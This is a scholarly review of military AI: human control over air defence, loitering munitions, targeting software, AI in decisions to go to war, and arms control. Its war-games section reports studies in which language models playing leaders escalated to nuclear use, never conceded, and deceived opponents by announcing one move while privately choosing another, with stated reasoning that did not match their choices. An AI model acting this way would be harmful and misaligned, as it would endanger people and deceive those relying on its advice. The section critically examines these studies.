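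*Air defence systems set problematic precedents* (Bode, 2021) introduces a study by Bode and Tom Watts based on a catalogue of 28 air defence systems. They concluded that automation had steadily reduced people's meaningful control over particular decisions to use force. Operators who used to track and aim now have a smaller but harder job, because they watch a screen with little to do for long periods and then have a few seconds to judge whether the system is right. They may not understand how it classified an object, and they often have no independent information to check the classification against.

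Bode and Watts examined five failures:

| Date | What happened | Deaths | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 | 290 | The crew took a climbing airliner for a descending fighter, against their own system's data |
| March 2003 | A US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado | 2 | The system classified the jet as a missile and the crew believed it |
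| April 2003 | A US Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 | 1 | The system reported a missile that did not exist |
| July 2014 | A Buk missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine | 298 | The crew probably mistook the airliner for a military aircraft, though little is known about what they saw |
| January 2020 | An Iranian unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 | 176 | Iranian investigators blamed a misaligned radar and an operator who fired without approval |

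Huelss (2019), in *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force*, focuses on the British Tornado that a US Patriot battery shot down in 2003. The official British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it covered generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq. Officials cleared the crew because they had followed procedures, and the United States kept the Patriot in service. Huelss infers that a standard of acceptable human control had emerged despite the known risk of deadly mistakes.

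This is good evidence because officials used the routine to judge people's conduct. But officials can find that a crew did nothing wrong without finding the arrangement satisfactory, and the inquiry's remarks about training read like criticism.

The F/A-18 case fits Bode's account better. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts that the battery's launchers were on standby and could not fire. When the false missile appeared, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired. The officer was supervising the weapon and gave the order deliberately, but she did not foresee that it would cause the system to fire.

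*Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, is a critical review of the book in which Bode and Huelss develop their argument. The reviewer, Commander Jason Highley of the US Navy, thinks that human failure was the root cause of all five cases and that they therefore reveal little about autonomy. If anything, he says, they support the case for having machines do more. He also complains that the book neglects the far more numerous times air defences worked. He points out that the automatic modes of the Vincennes's Aegis system do only what people have prescribed, that a crew can leave them at any time, and that the system's actions can be explained afterwards.

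Highley is right about the Vincennes, because the crew overruled a machine that was correct, which is nearly the opposite of passive supervision. He is less convincing on the Patriot, where the system's misclassification started the chain of events. Bode and Huelss could also reply that "human error" is too simple a label when designers gave the human a minute to decide, a misleading screen and training that discouraged doubt.

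The objection about successes is harder to answer. Nobody has compared the five failures with ordinary engagements, so they can show how control breaks down but not how often operators lack real control. A good safety record would not prove that operators have real control either, because a crew that approves everything the machine recommends will have an excellent record as long as the recommendations are correct.

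### Loitering munitions and the Kargu-2

A loitering munition, such as the Harpy, is an expendable drone that searches an area for a target and destroys itself in the attack. Companies have made them since the 1980s, and at least 15 armed forces have them. The person who launches one may not know exactly what it will hit. Bode reports that the anti-personnel models she and Watts examined have flight times of 15 minutes to six hours and ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres.

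In principle, the smallest munition could strike anywhere within about 79 square kilometres and the largest within almost 7,900. Crews can limit the search to a smaller area, but a school bus can still drive into it after launch. An operator who must approve the strike can notice the bus on her screen, but if the munition attacks by itself, a person may have last made a judgement several hours earlier.

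Most manufacturers say that a person supervises or approves each attack. Yet many models appear to have a dormant ability to attack without one, and Bode expects that an army under pressure will eventually use whatever abilities its weapons have. Jamming is an obvious reason to do so, because an operator who has lost the video link can no longer approve an attack. Both sides in Ukraine have fitted some drones with software that keeps following a target after the link fails. An operator normally selects that target first, so these drones show why armies want the dormant ability, but they are not evidence that armies have used it to choose targets.

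The best-known case is the Kargu-2, a small drone made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya the year before, in which forces allied to the government in Tripoli pursued General Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel suggested that Kargu-2s had "hunt[ed] down" the troops (quoted in Bode et al., 2023). It classed the drone as a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

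STM replied that an operator fully performs the Kargu-2's missions. Before the report, however, the company had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and image processing based on deep learning. A trade website had also mentioned possible facial recognition.

These statements may be consistent, since an army can own a weapon with an autonomous mode and never switch it on. The panel described what the drones were programmed to do, but it did not document a particular strike without an operator's involvement or identify anyone who died in one. The incident is therefore poor evidence that a drone attacked anyone in Libya autonomously, though many newspapers reported that one had.

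The STM case is better evidence of how manufacturers present autonomy. STM promoted autonomy to customers, then emphasised the operator once the public was paying attention. Israel Aerospace Industries has similarly said that its Harop munition autonomously "searches, finds, identifies, attacks and destroys targets". Companies evidently expect buyers to want autonomy and the public to dislike it. Bode and Huelss would see two standards of acceptable behaviour here, one procedural and one public.

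### Software that recommends targets

Decision support systems affect an earlier stage of an attack, and an officer's decision may depend on several of them. Bode argues that people then become parts of a larger machine, with less time to think, and may also have an "action bias", a preference for acting over doing nothing.

Huelss describes an early example from American intelligence, a surveillance programme called SKYNET that searched the records of 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan for unusual patterns. It identified Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist, as a possible member of al-Qaeda because of the journeys and calls he had made for his reporting. The software treated most people's behaviour as normal and marked departures from it as suspicious, although nobody had debated whether travelling like a reporter should make someone a suspect.

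American officials have spoken fairly openly about Project Maven's software for drone footage, which dates from 2017. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that such software had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on a single day. She also said that when her colleagues let AI suggest the order of attack or the best weapon, it often did worse than people. The researcher Emelia Probasco reported later that year that an army corps using Maven could match a targeting operation from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If so, each person had roughly a hundred times as much to oversee. The comparison drew on the corps's own experience in exercises and measured efficiency rather than the quality of decisions.

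Ukraine's government promotes Delta, a system that combines drone video, satellite images and other reports on a shared map. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the American software company Palantir, claimed in 2023 that his company was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. Karp was advertising a product, and neither his claim nor Delta's existence shows how carefully Ukrainian officers check the information they receive.

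It is undisputed that software helped to generate targets in Gaza. In November 2023 the Israeli military said that a system called the Gospel helped to produce targets at a fast pace. Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview that a machine had produced 100 new targets a day during the war of May 2021, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year.

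The account of how officers used Lavender comes from six unnamed intelligence sources who spoke to Yuval Abraham. Besides the 20-second approvals, they described a check of a sample of the software's results, which found that about one in ten was wrong. The military said that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom officers could attack. Both descriptions might fit the same software. A database that ranks people becomes a target list if officers treat it as one, and the sources and the military disagree about whether they did. The later *Washington Post* investigation complicates both accounts because it identified the level of confidence that commanders accepted as the main decision.

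Less is reliably known about the war with Iran in 2026. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools were helping his forces sift large amounts of data in seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision about what to shoot. His statement confirms that AI supported the campaign but does not show how many targets came from software or how long anyone spent on them. It also illustrates the two standards that Bode and Huelss describe, because Cooper praised the tools' speed and then reassured the public about human control.

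These cases are weaker evidence for the theory than air defence. Most of the practices are only a few years old, so researchers cannot yet trace decades of repetition. Bode also has to rely largely on the same journalism and official statements as everyone else.

### When a habit becomes a norm

Most constructivists think a norm involves a sense of obligation, which frequent behaviour can lack. Many motorists break the speed limit without believing that motorists should, and an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds may be ashamed of it. On this view, Bode and Huelss have found habits, and calling them norms obscures the difference between what armies do and what they consider right.

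Bode widens the definition of a norm. She argues that norms tell people what is appropriate and also make certain conduct seem normal. People in an organisation may feel they ought to do what is efficient, regardless of whether it is moral. Huelss similarly reverses the usual sequence in *Norms are what machines make of them*, where a perception of what is normal may come first and later become a rule about what people should do.

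Bode's answer is more persuasive when people enforce the habit. On a road where most people speed, a motorist who keeps to the limit may find another driver flashing his lights behind her because he treats the usual speed as the proper one. Likewise, a military routine has become a norm if officers rebuke those who depart from it or excuse those who follow it. The clearing of the Patriot crew meets this test, at least in part. One of Abraham's sources recalled superiors shouting for more targets, which would also be evidence of enforcement if others could confirm it.

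Without such a test, almost any repeated behaviour would count as a norm. Bode accepts that not every practice creates a norm, and says that a practice's weight depends on how many states take part and which ones. Her work on targeted killing shows that repetition can make a practice more acceptable against one kind of target without making it acceptable against all. The United States and Israel spent two decades killing suspected terrorists and defending the killings as lawful. Yet the American killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020 caused a serious controversy because he was a senior state official.

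### Necessity, secrecy and counter-evidence

Technical necessity is a simpler explanation for automatic air defence. A navy with 50 seconds to stop a missile would automate its guns even if its admirals disliked the idea.

If necessity alone explained reduced control, it would stay confined to emergencies, whereas if Bode is right, it should spread to decisions that are not urgent. A decision about whether to bomb a suspect's home rarely has to be made in 50 seconds, so the reported practice in Gaza fits her theory better than it fits necessity. But the practice fits equally well with the explanation that commanders wanted more targets, and nobody has shown that the officers or their software designers took air defence as a model.

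American policy offers some support to both sides. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy exempts certain human-supervised defences against sudden attack from the special senior review it requires for many other autonomous weapons. Officials wrote an established practice into policy, as Bode would expect. But they tied the exemption to attacks that leave little time, which suggests they saw it as an exception, not a general standard. The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, with its vision of AI that initiates actions while people monitor, goes well beyond that exception.

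Secrecy also makes it difficult for a practice to become a norm, because a norm is a shared understanding and armies can hardly share a routine that they hide from one another. The problem is manageable for air defence, since many states bought their systems abroad and received the designers' choices with the equipment, and allies train together. Software that an intelligence service builds for itself does not spread to other countries in these ways, so its users may have a local habit rather than an international norm.

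Secrecy also distorts the evidence. Outsiders usually learn what happened at a console only after someone has died and an inquiry has published its findings, so failures are bound to be over-represented. Strategic Studies Quarterly notes that the public has had decades to object to automatic air defences and has not done so. Bode would take this silence as a sign that a norm had formed without scrutiny. But people also stay silent about arrangements that satisfy them, so silence alone cannot show whether the public is satisfied with these systems or has never noticed them.

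Several kinds of observation would count against the theory:

- after a failure, an army gives operators more time or an independent check, and accepts a slower system
- designers of a new system leave people more control than its predecessor did
- diplomats cite weapons already in service as warnings instead of models
- investigators blame officers who followed a machine's advice without checking it.

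US Central Command tried AI advice on the order of attack and found that people did better. In Geneva, delegations have agreed to characterise autonomous weapons by what they can do, which could bring weapons that armies already own into the discussion. That agreement departs from the evasions Bode described in 2023 and suggests that public debate can catch up with practice. She has always allowed for this, calling it "an open, empirical question" whether a disputed practice gains full acceptance. But she does not say how much repetition, or by how many states, would answer the question, which makes her theory hard to refute.

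### Changing practice from below

Bode does not think the decline in control is inevitable. She argues that nobody planned the present standard, so policymakers should now choose one openly. She wants armed forces to begin by assigning particular people, from design to use, to the roles that Crootof and colleagues distinguished, such as correcting errors. They should then work out where a system helps its users think and where it hinders them, and set different thresholds for different levels of risk. She also wants them to borrow from research on how people work with computers in other fields where mistakes can kill.

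Timing matters because there are limits to what anyone can change once a system is in service, as she told Ruigrok. For instance, an army could commission targeting software that prompts officers for their own assessment before it shows its score. Adding that step would be much harder after officers had spent a year clicking through a list.

Since 2025, Bode's team has pursued this idea in a follow-up project, AutoPractices, which aims to turn the team's research on military routines into guidance for people who develop, buy and use military AI. Working on routines has an advantage over waiting for a treaty, because an army can change its own training or purchasing rules without the consent of Russia or the United States.

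The theory suggests that this will be difficult, because routines that reduce human control survive by being efficient, and a check slows officers down. A commander whose superiors count targets will be tempted to drop it. Another problem, raised in Strategic Studies Quarterly, is that Bode and Huelss seem to regard norms that emerge from practice as less legitimate than those that emerge from public debate. Guidance that researchers and officers write together would be open to the same criticism unless governments adopted it publicly.

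Governments would reduce both problems if they included the guidance in the tests a system must pass before they buy it. Testers could plant known errors among the system's recommendations and count how many the operators catch at the speed the army expects in war. If a system failed whenever its operators missed too many errors, suppliers would have a commercial reason to design consoles that make it easier for operators to disagree with the recommendations.

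## AI in decisions to go to war and in crises

Fewer scholars study AI in decisions to go to war than in targeting. Those who do ask what happens when software helps a government judge whether to go to war, or responds to an apparent attack before any minister knows of it. Governments keep such deliberations secret, so these scholars work mostly with arguments, historical comparisons and simulations.

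### Why the resort to force is a separate subject

International humanitarian law regulates how states fight, while the UN Charter limits when they may fight. The Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. A government could therefore obey one body of law while breaking the other, for example by fighting an illegal war with great care for civilians.

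Decisions to go to war are also harder to check for mistakes than decisions about targets. An officer may approve dozens of targets in a day, and the army can review a sample of them. A government decides on war perhaps a few times in a generation, and it never finds out what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

*Computer says, “war”?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a special issue of 14 articles on AI and the decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller describe how existing technology could affect that decision, either by advising leaders or by responding to a threat automatically.

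Governments and companies have tried forecasting software. A US special forces unit and its contractors built a program called Raven Sentry in Afghanistan between 2019 and 2021. It looked for links between past violence and weather data, social media, news reports and satellite images, and reportedly predicted insurgent attacks with 70 per cent accuracy. Rhombus Power, a national security consultancy, claims that its models predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine four months in advance.

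Neither example shows that software can reliably forecast wars between states. Insurgents in Afghanistan attacked often, so the program had many cases to learn from, but invasions are rare. Rhombus Power was describing its own product, and one correct forecast is weak evidence without a count of the product's false alarms.

Automated self-defence systems could start a war directly, rather than by advising decision-makers. Erskine and Miller mention encounters between underwater or aerial drones that escalate, and automatic responses to cyber attacks. Tactical actions are hard to separate from decisions to go to war in these cases, because a drone that fires on a foreign vessel in peacetime may commit its government to war.

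Erskine and Miller argue that diplomats have a "blind spot" about AI in decisions to go to war because they concentrate on weapons and the conduct of war. The criticism fits the CCW well but is slightly unfair to the American declaration of 2023, which defines military AI broadly enough to include software that advises defence leaders. However, the declaration gives no guidance on what a head of government should check before acting on a program's forecast of an attack.

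They also call the direct use of AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable", though they concede that their proposal is speculative. They cite no war that a government began on an AI system's advice. The public evidence concerns the stages before a decision, such as intelligence analysis and planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, an American project to have language models draft operations plans for the military commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

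### Four complications

Erskine and Miller group the likely problems into four "complications", which concern judgement, people's reliance on machines, explanation and organisations.

When a government tries to deter a rival, it estimates how cautious, frightened or proud the rival's leaders are. That estimate is of little use if a machine decides how the rival responds. In the special issue, the American law professor Ashley Deeks imagines an encounter between underwater vehicles that escalates into war, partly because one of them cannot interpret a warning shot. A human captain understands that a shell landing well ahead of his bow is a warning, but a machine built to detect attacks may register only that someone has opened fire.

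Contributors disagree about how relying on AI advice would affect leaders. Neil Renic argues that it would stop them developing the moral and political wisdom, including a sense of tragedy, that they need to ask the right questions about a war. Karina Vold is more hopeful and thinks software could help tired and emotional people by narrowing their options and helping them picture the consequences. Narrowing the options helps only if the software keeps the right ones. If it reduces twelve courses of action to three, leaders save time but may never learn that it removed a negotiated settlement.

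A state that goes to war has to justify itself to its citizens and to other governments. When Britain's Chilcot inquiry examined the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it could draw on minutes and letters that officials had written at the time. Sarah Logan asks how anyone could hold leaders to account if part of the reasoning took place inside a model that nobody can interpret. She proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, which can apportion blame without a complete record, rather than demanding transparent models. The invasion of Iraq also shows that governments can go to war on bad intelligence without AI.

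The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and Erskine and Miller expect each to develop its own AI systems. A president could then receive several conflicting AI assessments during a crisis. If officials merged them into one recommendation, the president might not learn that they had conflicted.

### How advice could weaken restraint

Erskine worries most that leaders will practise less restraint while still believing in it. She gave two reasons for this in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* in 2024.

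She calls one of them the risk of misplaced responsibility. A leader who thinks the software has weighed the moral question may feel less responsible for the war, but is still fully responsible for it. She sees the same danger in officers who defer to a machine.

The other risk is predicted permissibility. The traditional conditions for a just war require leaders to judge whether a rival will attack, whether anything short of war would stop it, and whether the war would do more harm than good. The answers are uncertain, and advisers often disagree about them. A program may replace that disagreement with a single figure that seems certain, and leaders may come to treat a high figure as permission to strike first.

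A warning system's accuracy figure can be misleading when attacks are rare. Suppose a government runs a system every month for 50 years, and its rival prepares to attack once in that time. If the system gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of the peaceful months, it will produce about 12 false alarms and at most one true one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the rival is preparing to attack is therefore at most about one in 13, but a leader who has heard that the system is 98 per cent accurate may think war is almost certain.

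States learn restraint partly by responding to criticism from other states and changing their own procedures. Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis argue that as AI systems spread through a government, which they call having "Borgs in the org", it may gradually lose some of this ability to learn. Other governments' disapproval would then have less effect on it.

One objection is that leaders have always been able to shift responsibility to their advisers. Erskine could reply that an adviser is a moral agent who can give reasons, admit doubt or resign in protest. Another objection is that software could strengthen restraint by showing leaders how badly a war might go. Russia's leaders evidently expected a quick victory over Ukraine in 2022, and a realistic forecast might have made them hesitate, if officials had been willing to show it to them. All three of Erskine's mechanisms are plausible,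 but the case for them is theoretical, and no one has measured them in governments deciding on war.

### The people who fit AI into government

Leaders need someone to explain what it means for an AI system to be "98 per cent accurate". *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) assigns this job to "integrators", who connect a system's developers with the leaders and advisers who use it. Integrators include project managers, lawyers, systems engineers and specialists in how people work with machines. They tell developers which decisions the system will inform and make sure that users can interpret and question its output.

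Müller and colleagues illustrate the role with older technologies. In the Second World War, Japanese forces reused codewords, which helped American cryptographers discover the plan to attack Midway. In 2025, senior American officials discussed an operation in Yemen in a group on the messaging app Signal. The app's encryption worked, but a journalist could read the discussion because one official's phone had saved the journalist's number under another contact's name, and the official added him by mistake.

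AI advice is harder to manage than codes because its failures are harder to detect. If an enemy can read coded messages, its actions may reveal this. But if a government strikes first because software classified troop movements as preparations for an attack, nobody can establish afterwards whether the attack would have come. Integrators can test parts of the system, such as whether it recognises a fuel truck in a satellite image, but they cannot test the recommendation to go to war in the same way.

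None of these historical cases involves AI, and the Signal case shows a problem that integrators may not be able to solve. Müller and colleagues believe that well-trained integrators would have noticed the risk and corrected it. But the officials should not have been discussing the operation on Signal at all, and a specialist would need considerable authority to stop ministers from using a convenient tool.

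Contributors to the special issue propose other institutional remedies. Mitja Sienknecht suggests an AI oversight body that would let designated people take responsibility for decisions for which nobody else can be held accountable. Yee-Kuang Heng recommends training leaders and changing the settings in which they meet, so that groupthink does not reinforce automation bias. A government could adopt either measure without waiting for an international agreement.

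### Speed, signals and second thoughts

Leaders in a crisis need time to discover mistakes and to tell each other what they intend. Kennedy and Khrushchev had 13 days in October 1962 to exchange letters, make offers and restrain their own officers. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to judge a satellite warning of American missiles, and in that time he decided it was probably false.

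Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer explained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) how automation could remove that time. They imagined two rivals' autonomous weapons operating close together in a severe crisis. Each side would fear losing its weapons to a first strike, so it would programme them to react at once. A sensor might then mistake a glint of sunlight for a missile's exhaust, and the weapons would exchange fire before anyone could intervene.

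Michael Horowitz argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that leaders' own fears add to the danger of war. A government that expects to lose quickly once fighting starts at machine speed has a reason to strike early. It also can't easily tell how much autonomy a rival's weapons have, because the difference is in the software. Horowitz thought the danger was limited, though, because commanders value control and may refuse to field weapons they don't trust.

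The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms drove American share prices down within minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law stresses that this happened in a tightly regulated market, and that people made it worse by selling. It argues that a "flash war" could develop even faster on an unpredictable battlefield. The crash also shows the value of a pause. After trading in an important futures contract stopped automatically for five seconds, its price began to recover. Rival armed forces have no shared exchange that could impose such a pause, and losses such as a sunken ship can't be reversed the way a fall in prices can.

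A clash between automated systems need not escalate into war at machine speed, however. Automatic air defences have shot down airliners and friendly aircraft, and governments then had days or weeks to decide how to respond. Just Security's *The Path to War Is Paved with Obscure Intentions* suggests that leaders might still escalate to punish a rival for letting a machine make a lethal decision. An apology for an accident might therefore be less effective if the other side regards the delegation itself as the offence.

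AI could also reduce the risk of war by giving leaders better information. Leaders sometimes fight because they misjudge a rival's strength or intentions, and AI might show them that troops are returning to barracks or that a second sensor contradicts an alarm. Faster analysis could also give them more time to decide. If a missile will land in ten minutes, software that cuts analysts' assessment of the warning from six minutes to one leaves a leader nine minutes to decide instead of four. The leader keeps the extra time only if the armed forces use it for deliberation rather than for a faster response.

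Erskine and Miller acknowledge that AI may be stabilising but warn that better surveillance can also frighten the side being watched. A state that hides its nuclear missiles on trucks or submarines feels safe because a rival cannot find them all. If AI makes them easier to find, the state may feel pressure to use them before it loses them. Satellites also reveal much more about where forces are than about what a leader is willing to risk. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) is more sceptical of the technology in general and argues that the uncertainty of competition between states will frustrate ambitious plans for military automation.

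### War games with language models

Researchers cannot watch a cabinet use AI in a real crisis, so some of them give language models the role of leaders.

In an early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues used five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each game, copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 turns. The games began from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyber attack, and the researchers ran each combination of model and opening ten times. Most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some built up their arms, and in rare cases a game ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

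The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people in *Human vs. Machine*. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played a crisis between the United States and China, and OpenAI's GPT models simulated teams in the same scenario. Many of the models' choices matched the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or sociopaths made little difference. These two tests are now mainly of historical interest, because companies have replaced the models several times.

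In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear-armed powers in a simulation. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

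Counting both sides of the game against itself, each model played a national leader 14 times:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2, both through simulated accidents |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no time limit, and won six of eight when there was one. A safety test without a deadline could therefore make a model look more restrained than it would be in a crisis. But Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully isolate the effect of time, because the scenarios with deadlines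 also differed from the rest in other ways.

Some of the results may reflect the game more than the models. Every match had a winner, and territory counted towards victory, so a concession brought a player closer to defeat. Payne calls the models' deception spontaneous, although the rules included a public signal and a separate private action, which made deception an obvious option. He also describes Gemini as cultivating a reputation for unpredictability, but the briefing had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Claude's argument that a rising power must seize its chance repeated a line from the scenario.

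*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses single questions instead of a game. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, then put each version to eight American and Chinese models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, which develops planning software for the US military and so has an interest in how people judge such models.

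In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The country being advised affected the rate more than the wording did. Averaged across the models, the rate was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the difference may be appropriate.

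The models often gave different advice when asked the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. A defence ministry could reduce that randomness, but it would then see the same answer every time and might not realise how easily the model could have given another.

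GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 9 of its 14 appearances in Payne's games, yet it almost never chose nuclear use when Jensen and colleagues asked it for a recommendation. Part of the gap arises because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in each game. Even a 2 per cent chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in a little over a quarter of games lasting 16 turns, which is about the average length of Payne's. The rest probably comes from the design of Payne's games, in which the models faced an opponent who hit back, could lose, and had several kinds of nuclear strike to choose from. Neither result therefore measures the model's general willingness to use nuclear weapons.

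Drinkall's simulations of targeting also suggest that models' behaviour can worsen as a crisis goes on. Across 90 games set in three regions, a score for the models' tolerance of civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all attacked civilian objects at least some of the time. Llama averaged 3.5 such strikes per game and Gemini 0.9.

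### From a simulated leader to a real government

A war game can reveal faults in an AI model that a government might buy, even if the model does not resemble a president. If the model's advice changes when someone adds a deadline or repeats the question, officials have good reason to distrust it, whatever the correct answer is.

The games are much weaker evidence about how a government would behave. Real leaders consult allies, wait for more information, talk to the other side in private and worry about their families. Jensen and colleagues concede that their list of options left out most such steps. In a small sample, they let models reject the listed options, and the models did so in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, often proposing combinations such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A military system would also have its own instructions and classified data, and might behave differently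 from the public models in these tests.

Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of explanation, much of which resembles the classic books on nuclear strategy. The models probably learned from those books and the commentary on them, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the books' theories describe real leaders. The explanations also may not show why a model made its choice. In one turn, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risk of further escalation, yet it threatened a strategic nuclear strike.

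Above all, none of these studies tested a human leader advised by a model, which is the arrangement governments say they intend. A leader might ignore reckless advice, or she might follow it and make a threat she would never have considered on her own. Researchers could test this by giving experienced officials the same crisis with and without AI advice. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of how people and models interact. They also call for collecting experts' answers to their scenarios, which would at least show whether the experts' answers agree with one another more often than each model's own answers do.

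## Whether rival powers can limit military AI

A government that strengthens its forces out of fear can end up less safe, because its rivals cannot be sure that it only wants to defend itself and so strengthen theirs. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most dangerous when weapons for attack and defence look alike. Software for the two usually does look alike. A program that recognises aircraft on radar could help a country protect its cities or find gaps in a neighbour's air defences. The neighbour's planners cannot see which use the country intends, so they have reason to prepare for an attack.

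### Whether there is an arms race

In 1958 Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in armaments by states with conflicting aims or mutual fears. Justin Haner and Denise Garcia applied the term to AI in *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (2019), which named the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union as the leaders in developing autonomous weapons. There is evidence of mutual fear too. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI to act faster than their adversaries. The revised American targeting doctrine reflects the same fear of falling behind.

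In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre disputed that military competition in AI was an arms race. Researchers generally identify arms races by unusually fast growth in military spending, and AI then took a very small share of the American defence budget. He also regarded AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a weapon. He still thought the competition was dangerous, because armed forces that feared falling behind might cut testing short and field unreliable systems.

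The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since Haner and Garcia looked at weapons programmes and Scharre looked at budgets. Spending on autonomous systems has grown since 2021, so his comparison needs repeating before anyone uses it to argue that there is no arms race today. The term matters in practice because negotiators who think they are stopping an arms race look for something to count, as their predecessors counted battleships and missiles. If Scharre is right about the danger, they would do better to discuss how each side tests its systems.

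### Why software is harder to limit than ships

Arms control means agreements between rivals to limit weapons or their use. In the Washington treaty of 1922, the main naval powers capped the tonnage of their battleships without providing for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* that this was possible because intelligence services could recognise warships during construction. Warships had large guns and heavy armour, and shipyards built them differently from merchant vessels.

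Those services would have nothing similar to look for under an agreement to keep an approval step in targeting software, because weapons with and without the step can look identical. A navy could copy a program that skips the step to its whole fleet at almost no cost, and it could not prove that it had kept a promise to delete every copy. Civilians also use much of the underlying technology. For example, a program that picks out vehicles in drone video could serve a traffic authority as well as an artillery unit.

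Computer chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and few companies can make the most advanced ones. The United States already restricts China's supply without China's agreement. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. But a count of chips is only a rough guide to the AI a country could develop. It does not show whether an officer has to approve an attack, and a finished model can run on far less hardware than training it required.

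### When inspectors can do their job

Rivals need enough information to catch cheating, but every inspection exposes secrets. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology determine how severe this trade-off is.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people produce it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need closer access. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. When a technology is widely used, inspectors checking one weapon can learn about many others.

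| | Military use is easy to recognise | Military use is hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none | Cyber weapons, and space technology after 1970: no agreement |

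Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Space technology moved into it during the Cold War. Early satellites had few uses and obvious purposes, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit but included no way to verify this. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces relied on satellites for much of their work. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for Moscow to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the disclosures needed for inspections could create "an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks failed between 1978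 and 1989.

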